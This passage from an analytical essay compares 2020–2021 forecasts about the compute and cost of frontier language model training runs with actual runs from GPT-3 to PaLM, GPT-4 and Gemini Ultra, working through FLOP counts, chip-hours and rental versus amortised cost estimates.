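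Catanzaro returned to the subject later in 2021, in a talk at the AI Hardware Summit in Silicon Valley. He suggested that a single model might soon require more than a billion dollars' worth of computer time, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*. The article also gives GPT-3's cost as about $12 million, more than twice the usual estimate, and the doubling time for large language models' parameter counts as two months.

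That growth rate is weak support for the forecast. At that pace, parameter counts grow 64-fold in a year, which would have taken GPT-3's 175 billion to 11 trillion by May 2021. No dense model was close to that size by then. In the same talk, Catanzaro said that a billion-dollar model "would need to reinvent an entire company" and that its owner would have to be able to use it in many different contexts.

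### Budgets and prices over several decades

In mid-2021 Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, made an estimate with a much longer horizon. He wanted to know whether future training runs could become large enough to match human abilities. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) multiplies a few rough figures to find the right order of magnitude, starting with a simple product:

training compute = budget × FLOP per dollar

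For the low end of the budget, Dewey compared AI with other sciences. The largest documented training runs had cost a few million dollars each, which was a lot for computer science. But launching a satellite costs $10 million to $500 million, a Mars lander costs $1 billion to $3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider costs about $1 billion a year to run. He thought that if deep learning became a field of costly experiments, the budgets of the largest runs could gradually rise to about $1 billion.

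For the high end, he imagined that AI had become critical to competition between countries. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 1% of American output a year for a few years. Scaled to the economy of 2020, that would be about $60 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $140 billion for Apollo. A programme of that size could pay for a few training runs a year at $10 billion to $100 billion each. He added that Google already had about $180 billion in annual revenue, so a company might one day spend as much on a project it considered essential.

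Dewey took his 2020 price of compute, about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, from Cotra's work. Between 1970 and 2010, the computation a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every five to ten years. He thought this growth was more likely to slow down than to speed up, although demand for AI might encourage companies to develop cheaper, specialised chips. He settled on a range of 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, which is 100 to a million times the 2020 figure. Reaching the lower figure would take 20 years at the slower historical rate, and reaching the higher one would take 30 years at the faster rate.

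His range for the largest future runs follows from multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones:

$10⁹ × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar = 10²⁸ FLOP

$10¹¹ × 10²³ FLOP per dollar = 10³⁴ FLOP

These runs would use between 32,000 and 32 billion times GPT-3's compute. Dewey considered them most plausible for megaprojects 20 to 50 years in the future, between 2041 and 2071.

He then compared this compute with estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He calculated that a model with 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters should match the brain at any task that takes a person a second or less. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how large a model each budget could train. His formula gives 127 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, reasonably close to the real 175 billion. He concluded that there was a reasonable chance of matching human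 abilities on all but the most difficult tasks, and that smaller projects might match many of them much sooner.

Dewey set no date for the first billion-dollar run. His lower figure is based on a $1 billion budget and prices he expected only after decades, but he did not claim that companies would wait that long to spend the money. At the 2020 price, $1 billion would buy 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 320 times GPT-3's compute, which is close to the 275 times implied by Jones's higher price.

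In mid-2022 Dewey added a note that his analysis already felt out of date. Newer models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla had achieved better results by using extra compute to train on more data instead of adding parameters. This affects his estimates of model size and training data, but not the product of budget and price.

### Forecasts stated in parameters

The October 2020 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, predicted that the race to build larger language models would continue and produce the first ten-trillion-parameter model within 12 months. That is 57 times GPT-3's parameter count, so parameter counts would have to double about every two months, the rate Nvidia later cited.

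A dense model with ten trillion parameters, trained on the same amount of text as GPT-3, would need:

6 × 10¹³ × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 57 times GPT-3's compute. If the developer also used 57 times as much training text, the compute would be about 3,300 times GPT-3's. A mixture-of-experts model might need less compute than GPT-3, as the Switch Transformer did. A company could therefore have fulfilled the prediction without a jump in compute or spending.

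In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, an American company that makes unusually large AI chips, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. He said he had learned this from talking to OpenAI and that the model would not be ready for several years. At the time, he was promoting a system that Cerebras had designed for models of about that size.

A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need 570 times GPT-3's compute even if it trained on no more text than GPT-3. At Cotra's 2020 price, that would cost $1.8 billion. If the text grew in proportion to the parameters, the model would need over 300,000 times GPT-3's compute, far more than Cotra expected a company to afford in the 2020s. Feldman's figure therefore implied a dense model with very little training data for its size, a mixture-of-experts model, or a much longer wait than "several years".

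Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher on AI risk, expected compute to grow much faster than parameters. His essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, posted on LessWrong in August 2021, describes the future year by year as a story. In the story, the largest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train. In 2024 companies train nothing substantially bigger and spend their money on refining existing models. Kokotajlo put the largest training run up to that point at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

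This is 160 times GPT-3's compute for a model with only three times as many parameters. By the rule of 6, it implies about 17 trillion training tokens:

(5 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

GPT-3 had used 300 billion tokens. The increase makes sense because the models in the story train on images and video as well as text. Kokotajlo thus expected a hundredfold run in 2023, but no thousandfold run by the end of 2024. He assigned no probabilities to these figures, but they are unusually easy to check because he gave a year, a price, a parameter count and an amount of compute.

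### The deadlines compared

Cotra's figures are most directly comparable with Jones's, because both wrote in July 2020 and both estimated the cost of compute for a final training run. For January 2022, when Jones's 18 months ended, Cotra's projection reached about $80 million and 44 times GPT-3's compute, less than half of what Jones's forecast required.

Cotra's path implies that the hundredfold run would come a little over two years after July 2020, and Kokotajlo's story implies two and a half to three and a half years. The $1 billion forecasts that gave a near-term date allowed at least four and a half years. Only the State of AI Report predicted a jump of comparable size within a year, and its forecast was for parameter count.

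| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Claim | Time allowed | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | July 2020 | Projects a hundred times larger | "Months", later at most 18 | 100 |
| Cotra | July 2020 | A run costing at least $20 million | 5 months (end of 2020) | 8 |
| Cotra | July 2020 | A run costing at least $80 million | 17 months (end of 2021) | 44 |
| Cotra | July 2020 | A run costing $1 billion | About 4.5 years (2025) | 1,270 |
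| State of AI Report | October 2020 | A model with ten trillion parameters | 12 months (October 2021) | 57 if dense and trained on as much text as GPT-3 |
| Catanzaro | Early 2021 | A company "could" spend $1 billion of compute time on one model | 5 years (early 2026) | 110 to 1,300 |
| Dewey | Mid-2021 | Runs costing $1 billion to $100 billion, at future prices | 20 to 50 years (2041 to 2071) | 32,000 to 32 billion |
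| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | A run costing hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to 28 months (2023) | 160 |
| Feldman | August 2021 | GPT-4 with about 100 trillion parameters | "Several years" | 570 if dense and trained on as much text as GPT-3 |

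## 2020 to mid-2022: what was trained, up to PaLM

For more than a year after GPT-3, companies that published large models trained them with less compute than OpenAI had used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, lists nine models from the first 14 months. The one that used the most compute, Google's Switch Transformer, took about a quarter as much as GPT-3. In August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published Jurassic-1-Jumbo, the first model on the list to use more compute than GPT-3 (1.2 times as much).

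The table shows GPT-3 and five of the models that followed it.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.57 trillion (mixture-of-experts) | – | 8.2 × 10²² | 0.26 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
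| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 |

The compute figures for the five later models come from Epoch AI, except Chinchilla's, which comes from a comparison by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute. The website Dataku gives the token counts for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the token count is the one that its compute implies by the rule of 6:

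(8.6 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 530 × 10⁹) ≈ 270 × 10⁹

For Gopher, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth less than Epoch AI's figure. That would make Gopher's training compute 1.6 times GPT-3's instead of twice.

Epoch AI also lists FLAN, a Google model from September 2021 with 137 billion parameters, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or six times GPT-3's compute. That figure is probably too high. FLAN's listed cost is only $200,000, the same as for LaMDA, a Google model with less than a fifth of that compute. FLAN's listed compute and cost would mean that Google got 12 times as much compute per dollar for FLAN as for PaLM. Even if the compute figure is right, it is well short of ten times GPT-3's.

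### Parameters rose faster than compute

Parameter counts grew much more than training compute. The Switch Transformer had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Wu Dao 2.0, which a Chinese state-backed institute announced in June 2021, had ten times as many. Excluding FLAN, the largest training run in 2021 used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Fedus and colleagues at Google added parameters without adding compute because they suspected that a larger number of parameters improves a model regardless of the total compute spent on it. They reported that their largest models trained four times as fast as the older T5-XXL. This approach saved compute, whereas Jones had expected companies to buy much more of it.

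Dense models grew more slowly. The largest went from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion in 17 months, doubling about every 11 months. Nvidia had said in 2021 that models were doubling in size every two months.

In his 2020 essay, Gwern had told readers to watch whether organisations outside the small group already training large models would join in. They did, but they mostly stopped at roughly GPT-3's size and did not try to overtake OpenAI. Naver, a South Korean internet company, trained HyperCLOVA with 0.6 times GPT-3's compute in 2021, and Meta trained OPT-175B with 1.4 times as much as GPT-3 in 2022.

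### The ten-trillion-parameter model

The State of AI Report had predicted a model with ten trillion parameters within 12 months of October 2020. In October 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba presented one, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *M6-10T*).

Their main problem was memory, because ten trillion parameters do not fit on a few hundred chips. They first trained a version in which all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which needed far less memory and took 14 seconds per training step. They then gave each layer its own copy of the parameters and let the copies diverge as training continued. They now had to keep part of the model in the computers' ordinary memory, and a step took about 180 seconds.

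Alibaba's run lasted around 10 days on at most 512 V100s, the type of chip OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so it took no more than 14 chip-years. Lin and colleagues put GPT-3's training at about 300 chip-years, and the speed OpenAI reported implies about 400. If Alibaba's chips ran as fast as OpenAI's, the run used about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.5% of GPT-3's compute.

The prediction was therefore correct as worded, but came true without any jump in compute or spending. It is also unclear how good the model was. Lin and colleagues found that it predicted text better than their earlier one-trillion-parameter model after the same number of training examples, but they left open whether it would do better at practical tasks. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), a mid-2022 review of the field, dismisses the parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models as unimpressive and questions how much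 of the recent Chinese work on them had any value.

A dense model of that size was far out of reach. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens for each parameter. At the same ratio, ten trillion parameters need 200 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹³ × (2 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 38,000 times GPT-3's compute. The machine on which Google trained PaLM in 64 days would have needed more than 800 years.

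The other parameter forecasts had later dates. Feldman had allowed several years for a GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo had expected models with about half a trillion parameters in 2023, and Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM reached that size early. PaLM used only a twentieth of the compute in his story, which is another reason to judge his forecast by compute.

### PaLM

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, describe it as a dense model with 540 billion parameters, trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. The rule of 6 gives its compute:

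6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP

(2.53 × 10²⁴) ÷ (3.14 × 10²³) ≈ 8

That is about 29,000 PFLOP/s-days. Heim rounded the multiple up to ten and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a model with more compute. In June 2022 Google used slightly more compute for Minerva, a version of PaLM that it had trained further on mathematical text. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), puts Minerva at roughly nine times GPT-3's compute. No larger run was publicly known by the middle of 2022.

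For most of PaLM's training run, Google used 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips, its largest training system up to then. Microsoft and Nvidia had used up to 2,240 A100 chips for Megatron-Turing NLG, and DeepMind up to 4,096 of the older TPU v3 chips for Gopher. Jones had worried in 2020 that very large numbers of chips would be difficult to connect. Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM's chips ran at 57.8% of their peak speed, a record for language models of that scale. Connecting several thousand chips was evidently no longer a serious obstacle, but by Jones's figures a hundredfold run in six months would have required 100,000.

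The extra compute produced a much better model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, PaLM scored 69.3% and GPT-3 43.9%, according to Dataku. But Chinchilla scored 67.6% with less than a quarter of PaLM's compute. Google had followed the older recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, as commenters on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* pointed out, and used most of its additional compute to add parameters.

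DeepMind had shown with Chinchilla that large models were being trained on too little text for their size. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on almost five times as much text, and it performed better with about the same compute. Developers then began to use more of their compute for training on additional text and less for adding parameters. Gwern predicted that no dense model would exceed PaLM's parameter count.

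### Estimates of PaLM's cost

Google did not say what PaLM cost, but it did disclose the hardware and the hours. It used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, including some downtime and repeated steps:

(6,144 × 1,200) + (3,072 × 336) = 8,404,992 chip-hours

The table compares four outside estimates, including one from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. The last column shows each estimate divided by the number of chip-hours.

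| Estimate | Measure | Cost of PaLM | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Amortised cost | $3 million | $0.36 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | Training time on the disclosed hardware | $8.0 million | $0.95 |
| Heim | Rental cost | At least $11 million | $1.31 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Rental cost, adjusted for inflation | $12.4 million | $1.47 |

The cost estimates vary mainly because some assume owned chips and others assume rented ones. For PaLM, the rental cost is about four times the amortised cost, twice the usual ratio, because Google designs its own chips and does not pay Nvidia's profit margin.

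This also makes the amortised cost hard to estimate. Google rents out TPUs but has never sold them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues considered two substitutes for the TPU v4: a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and the price of a comparable chip from another company, $12,119. They settled on the geometric mean, $5,176. With servers and networking, this comes to about $10,400 per chip. PaLM's chip-hours amount to 960 chip-years, and the hardware loses value at an initial rate of 32% a year, so the hardware cost is:

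960 × $10,400 × 0.32 ≈ $3.2 million

This is close to Epoch AI's figure, which also includes electricity and allows for the age of the chips. The result would be $1.4 million with the lower chip price and $7.6 million with the higher one.

Cottier had reached a similar figure by a different method in his 2023 report for Epoch AI. He based his estimates on the average trend in graphics processor prices rather than the actual chips used. He assumed that developers replace their hardware every two years and achieve 35% of its peak speed. By this method, the most expensive run up to mid-2022 was Minerva, at $3.27 million.

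The rental estimates differ mainly in the price used for a chip-hour, and they differ even more for other models. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition puts Megatron-Turing NLG at $11.4 million, well above its figure for PaLM. The 2024 edition, prepared with Epoch AI, puts it at $6.4 million, about half its figure for PaLM. Such estimates can distinguish a $10 million training run from a $1 billion one, but they cannot reliably rank models with similar costs.

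All the estimates of PaLM's cost are far below $1 billion. Even the cluster's purchase price was probably about $64 million by Cottier and colleagues' method, or $150 million with their highest chip price.

Spending had also risen much less than compute. The 2024 edition gives GPT-3's rental cost as $4.3 million, so PaLM cost 2.9 times as much for eight times the compute. By Epoch AI's amortised figures, the cost rose only from $2 million to $3 million. Jones had expected larger budgets to produce the jump. By the rental figures, however, cheaper compute contributed about as much to the increase as extra spending did, and by the amortised figures it contributed most of the increase.

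Cotra's early figures were also too high, at least for published models. She had expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but the most expensive language model published by then was probably Megatron-Turing NLG, at $6 million to $11 million. PaLM used about as much compute as her forecast implied for the end of 2020, but Google announced it 15 months later. The $450 million figure for 2021, which researchers in Washington got by extending OpenAI's old trend, was too high by a factor of 40 to 70.

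### Jones's retraction

Jones had given up his forecast a year before PaLM. In April 2021, nine months after his post, a reader noted that no publicly known project had come close to using a hundred times GPT-3's compute and asked whether he had changed his mind. Jones replied that he now found the post rather "shrill" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He said that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears and that he was not unhappy about it.

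GPT-3 had changed his views so much that he dropped everything to work on AI safety, and he thought his mistake was assuming that many others would react as strongly. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to do so, even among people he would have expected to.

He still believed that company budgets allowed for far larger AI projects, so in his view the overhang remained. But persuading the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought", as some of his readers had warned in 2020.

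Jones replaced his forecast with a weaker one. He saw a "substantial chance" that somebody would reveal something ten times larger within 18 months, and thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He did not say whether the 18 months began with his original post or with his reply, but he described them as the upper limit of a timeline "measured in months", which suggests that he was counting from the original post.

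| Start of the 18 months | Deadline | Largest run published by then | Ten times GPT-3's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | End of January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 2.7 times | No |
| April 2021 | October 2022 | Minerva, about 9 times | Just short |

On the first reading, the forecast clearly failed. On the second, it missed narrowly, though PaLM would count as a success if rounded as Heim did. OpenAI had already trained the much larger GPT-4 by then but had not published it, so it did not meet Jones's wording, "revealed". By either deadline, Alibaba had a model with more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it should not count because Jones was answering a question about compute. Jones was right that a hundredfold increase was very unlikely.

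### Why no company paid for a larger run

Gwern returned to the question in 2021. He thought GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the amount a company could easily spend on a single computer science project. He thought a much larger model would need a much larger budget, though still a modest one by the standards of other industries. He compared it to a tenth of the cost of a failed drug, or a thousandth of the cost of a failed fusion reactor.

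In his view, nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling, wanted to commit that much money, or felt that a race was about to begin. As a result, some companies imitated GPT-3, but none trained a model a hundred times larger. He said that OpenAI, too, was relying on its past success while it turned into a software business. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had just founded with $124 million, also seemed to be in no hurry. He noted that the price of compute kept falling, so the gap between what companies could train and what they did train would grow.

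The published runs fit this account. Their cost at rental prices rose from about $4 million for GPT-3 to about $12 million for PaLM, an amount a large company's research division could pay without changing the company's plans. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern expected $10 million runs to become an ordinary operating expense over the following two years. He also wrote that most researchers still had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it.

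A chip shortage, which Gwern's review also mentions, is another possible explanation. Many researchers never obtained an A100, and five-year-old V100s were still in heavy use. The shortage may have held back companies that bought their chips from Nvidia, but it explains less about Google, which had its own chips. Gwern also thought that the pandemic had distracted people from progress in AI.

A training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have needed 12.4 times as much compute as PaLM, or about 104 million chip-hours on the same hardware. By this rough estimate, Google could have trained such a model in a year with 12,000 chips, about twice as many as it used for PaLM, at a rental cost of roughly $154 million. This supports Gwern's view that the main obstacle was willingness to pay.

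Even a willing company might not easily have met Jones's deadline of January 2022. The TPU v4 only became available in 2021, so a year-long run on it would probably have finished too late. The company could instead have started by early 2021 on chips of GPT-3's generation, but renting them would have cost more than three times as much, and it would have run into the supply shortage Jones had described.

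## Mid-2022 to 2023: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first hundredfold run

In mid-2022 the largest publicly known training runs were PaLM and Minerva, which used eight to nine times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI was close to finishing a much larger one, GPT-4, which it completed in August. It released ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. Google's Gemini Ultra, published in December 2023, was probably the first publicly known run to reach a hundred times GPT-3's compute.

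| Event | Date | Months after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's 18 months end | January 2022 | 18 |
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | August 2022 | 25 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 28 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-4 | March 2023 | 32 |
| Google publishes Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 41 |

### How large GPT-4's training run was

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company spent the seven months before publication testing and adjusting the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The report's graphs of performance against compute use a scale on which GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can compare OpenAI's smaller test models with GPT-4 but can't work out how much compute GPT-4 used.

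Outsiders have therefore had to work from reports about the hardware. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 67 times GPT-3's, from the type of chip and the length of the run. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the organisation's database, lists 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Suppose they ran at a third of their peak speed, or 104 trillion operations a second each. In one day the cluster would perform:

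25,000 × (104 × 10¹²) × 86,400 ≈ 2.25 × 10²³ FLOP

At that rate it would repeat GPT-3's training in about 34 hours and reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 93 days. At the higher speed that Catanzaro's team at Nvidia had achieved with the same type of chip, it would reach that total in 60 days.

The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 to 140 times GPT-3's compute. That interval includes the hundredfold threshold of 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-five chance that GPT-4 was a hundredfold run. On the assumptions above, OpenAI would have crossed the threshold by running the cluster for another six or seven weeks.

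Unconfirmed reports about the model's design give a second check. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, cites reports of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, and the database table mentions a second-hand figure of 13 trillion training tokens. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that much text, far above the top of Epoch AI's range, and the cluster would have taken well over a year and a half. With the central estimate, the rule of 6 instead gives the number of active parameters:

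(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 13 × 10¹²) ≈ 270 × 10⁹

The three figures are consistent only if GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 15% to 27% of its parameters for each token. None of the reports gives a parameter count close to the 100 trillion that Feldman had relayed from his conversations with OpenAI.

### Scoring forecasts against a secret run

By the central estimate, GPT-4 was two-thirds of the size Jones had forecast, and it finished training seven months after the 18-month limit he later gave. A 93-day run that ended in August would have begun in about May 2022, so no such run was in progress when the limit expired in January. However, OpenAI must have planned the run and secured the chips some time before May, and a reader who takes Jones's "projects" to mean approved budgets could argue that one existed by his deadline. That project would have been at OpenAI, though, and Jones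 had written of Google and Facebook.

Secrecy makes more difference to the assessment of forecasts that allowed a few years for the jump. Interpolating smoothly between Cotra's figures for 2021 and 2025 gives a largest run in August 2022 with about 90 times GPT-3's compute and a cost of about $140 million. GPT-4 used an estimated 67 times GPT-3's compute, at a rental cost of $78 million, so both figures were within a factor of two of her forecast. At the end of 2022, however, GPT-4 was still secret, and her forecast would have looked much too optimistic because the largest known run, Minerva, had used only a tenth of the expected compute.

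The superforecasters whose median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million had the same problem. OpenAI finished GPT-4 during their tournament. Its training run already cost more than twice that figure at compute rental prices, but only a small group of people knew this.

OpenAI eventually said when it trained GPT-4 but has never disclosed how much compute it used, so whether the run reached a hundred times GPT-3's compute is still unconfirmed.

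### The scaling law at 67 times GPT-3

Jones had been unsure whether the scaling law would hold for much larger runs. Training GPT-4 took about 243,000 PFLOP/s-days of compute, more than twice the highest level at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their trend lines to cross.

OpenAI tested the law directly. Its researchers trained a series of small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured how well each predicted text from the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They then fitted a curve of the form

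L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the prediction error, C is the compute, and c is a remainder that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the large run began, and without looking at its early results, they used the curve to predict GPT-4's final error. The prediction was accurate. They also predicted the model's success at a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and were close except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

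Such predictions make a large run less risky, because a company can estimate the result from runs costing a few thousand dollars before it commits the full budget. However, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error better than its usefulness. The report says some abilities remained hard to forecast, and on one task GPT-4 reversed a trend in which larger models had done worse.

The extra compute also gave GPT-4 abilities that people outside the field could recognise. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of human candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on the MMLU test, compared with PaLM's 69.3%.

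### What GPT-4 cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. This is the only figure from the company. Meyer calls it vague because Altman did not say what it covered. Outside estimates range from $40 million to $800 million.

| Figure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Hardware value used up in the final training run, plus energy | $40 million |
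| Rental cost | The final training run at cloud prices | $78 million |
| Hardware for the whole project | Hardware value used up in the final run and all experiments | $90 million |
| Altman's figure | "Training", not further defined | More than $100 million |
| Development cost | Hardware, energy and research staff | $140 million to $190 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | 25,000 A100s with servers and networking | $800 million |

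The rental figure is from Stanford HAI, and the amortised cost, the project's hardware cost and the purchase price are from Cottier and colleagues. The development cost follows from their finding that hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total.

Most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures comes from counting the same machines in different ways. The purchase price works out at $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Buyers could get A100s from about August 2020, so by May 2022 the hardware had lost 43% of its value on Cottier and colleagues' assumptions. A run of 93 days on 25,000 chips takes 56 million chip-hours, or 6,400 chip-years, and each chip-year uses up about 32% of what value remains:

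6,400 × $32,000 × 0.57 × 0.32 ≈ $37 million

Electricity adds about $3 million, bringing the estimated total to $40 million. The run accounts for a twentieth of the cluster's purchase price because OpenAI used the cluster for only three months, when the hardware was no longer new.

The rental cost depends on the kind of contract. Stanford HAI's figure comes to $1.40 per chip-hour for 56 million chip-hours, roughly the rate cloud companies charged customers who committed for three years. At Amazon's hourly price from early 2021, the same run would have cost nearly three times as much. Cottier and colleagues prefer the lower rates because they found from several cloud companies' quotes that large customers can negotiate well below published prices.

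Altman's figure is compatible with several of these. If OpenAI paid Microsoft $1.80 per chip-hour instead of $1.40, the final training run alone would have cost $100 million. If it paid less, he may have been including experiments and failed runs. He gave no upper limit, so even the full development cost is consistent with his statement. But the $40 million can't be the total OpenAI spent on the model if his statement is accurate.

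GPT-4 cost $200 million or less by every measure except the purchase price of its cluster. The estimate of that price could be off by up to a factor of two, so the cluster may have cost $1 billion or more. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the cost rose 18-fold by Stanford HAI's rental figures, while the compute rose 67-fold. OpenAI used about 16 times as many chip-hours at a similar hourly price, and the chips ran about four times as fast.

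### Gemini Ultra

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of a family of models trained on text, images, audio and video. Like OpenAI, Google did not disclose its model's training compute. Epoch AI combined two weak kinds of evidence to estimate it at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times GPT-3's.

The first is the model's test scores. For each of several tests, Epoch AI draws a curve relating score to training compute among models whose compute is known, finds the compute that matches the new model's score, and takes the median across the tests. To test this method, it left out models one at a time and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the true 3.8 × 10²⁵, which would have put a real hundredfold run below the threshold. Gemini Ultra's estimate is only 1.6 times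 the threshold, so test scores alone cannot show whether its training compute exceeded it.

The hardware is better evidence, if the reports about it are right. *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 TPU v4 chips, the type Google had used for PaLM. Each chip averaged about 84 trillion operations a second over PaLM's whole run, including interruptions. At that speed, 57,000 chips would reach the hundredfold threshold in 76 days and Epoch AI's estimate in about four months. To fall short of the threshold, Google would have had to stop unusually early or use the chips less efficiently than it had two years before.

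Gemini Ultra is therefore the best candidate for the first published hundredfold run, and GPT-4 is the only other serious candidate. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes three others from 2023: GPT-4, its revised version GPT-4 Turbo, and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection. Epoch AI estimates that all three used less than a hundred times GPT-3's compute. The first hundredfold run that can be confirmed without such estimates is Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta published its parameter and token counts, from which the rule of 6 gives 121 times GPT-3's compute. The first hundredfold run thus ended in August 2022 at the earliest and became public by July 2024 at the latest.

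Google has not said when it finished training Gemini Ultra. If testing and writing up took the 60 days that Cottier and colleagues assume, the run ended in about October 2023. That is 39 months after Jones's post, more than twice his 18 months. The run fits much better with Kokotajlo's August 2021 story, in which the largest run up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The estimated rental cost of Gemini Ultra is more than six times its estimated amortised cost, compared with twice for GPT-4. Stanford HAI puts the rental cost at $191 million, the highest in its survey. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost at $30 million, less than GPT-4's.

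The gap is easier to understand in chip-hours. At the $1.47 that Stanford HAI's figures imply for PaLM, $191 million pays for 130 million chip-hours, or 14,900 chip-years. That would be 95 days on the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues value each of Google's chips, with servers and networking, at about $10,400, a third of the price of an A100 in OpenAI's cluster. The TPU v4 was also about two years old by the time of the run and had lost nearly half its value:

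14,900 × $10,400 × 0.52 × 0.32 ≈ $26 million

Electricity explains most of the remaining $4 million. A cloud customer training the same model would have paid for Google's profit as well as its hardware, and would not have got the full discount for the age of the chips. Cloud prices also include energy and networking, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* The $30 million is the better guide to what the run cost Google, and the $191 million to what it would have cost a company without its own chips. Neither figure is precise, and Cottier and colleagues' estimates for models trained on TPUs can be wrong by a factor of five.

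By their method, development cost about $130 million, including experiments at the usual ratio and research staff at 49% of the total. That staff share is the highest among the four models they examined, partly because Google named 941 contributors, and they suspect it is too high. By the same method, buying 57,000 chips with servers and networking would have cost about $600 million, with a range of $250 million to $1.4 billion depending on the chip price used.

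### Against Jones's billion dollars

Jones had allowed "$1bn or more" for a hundredfold increase, although at his own two prices the compute would have cost $364 million or $9.1 million. The table shows the cost of exactly 100 times GPT-3's compute at the prices of three actual runs.

| Run | Amortised cost per PFLOP/s-day | Rental cost per PFLOP/s-day | A hundredfold run at those prices |
|---|---|---|---|
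| GPT-3 | $550 | $1,190 | $200 million to $430 million |
| GPT-4 | $165 | $320 | $60 million to $117 million |
| Gemini Ultra | $52 | $330 | $19 million to $120 million |

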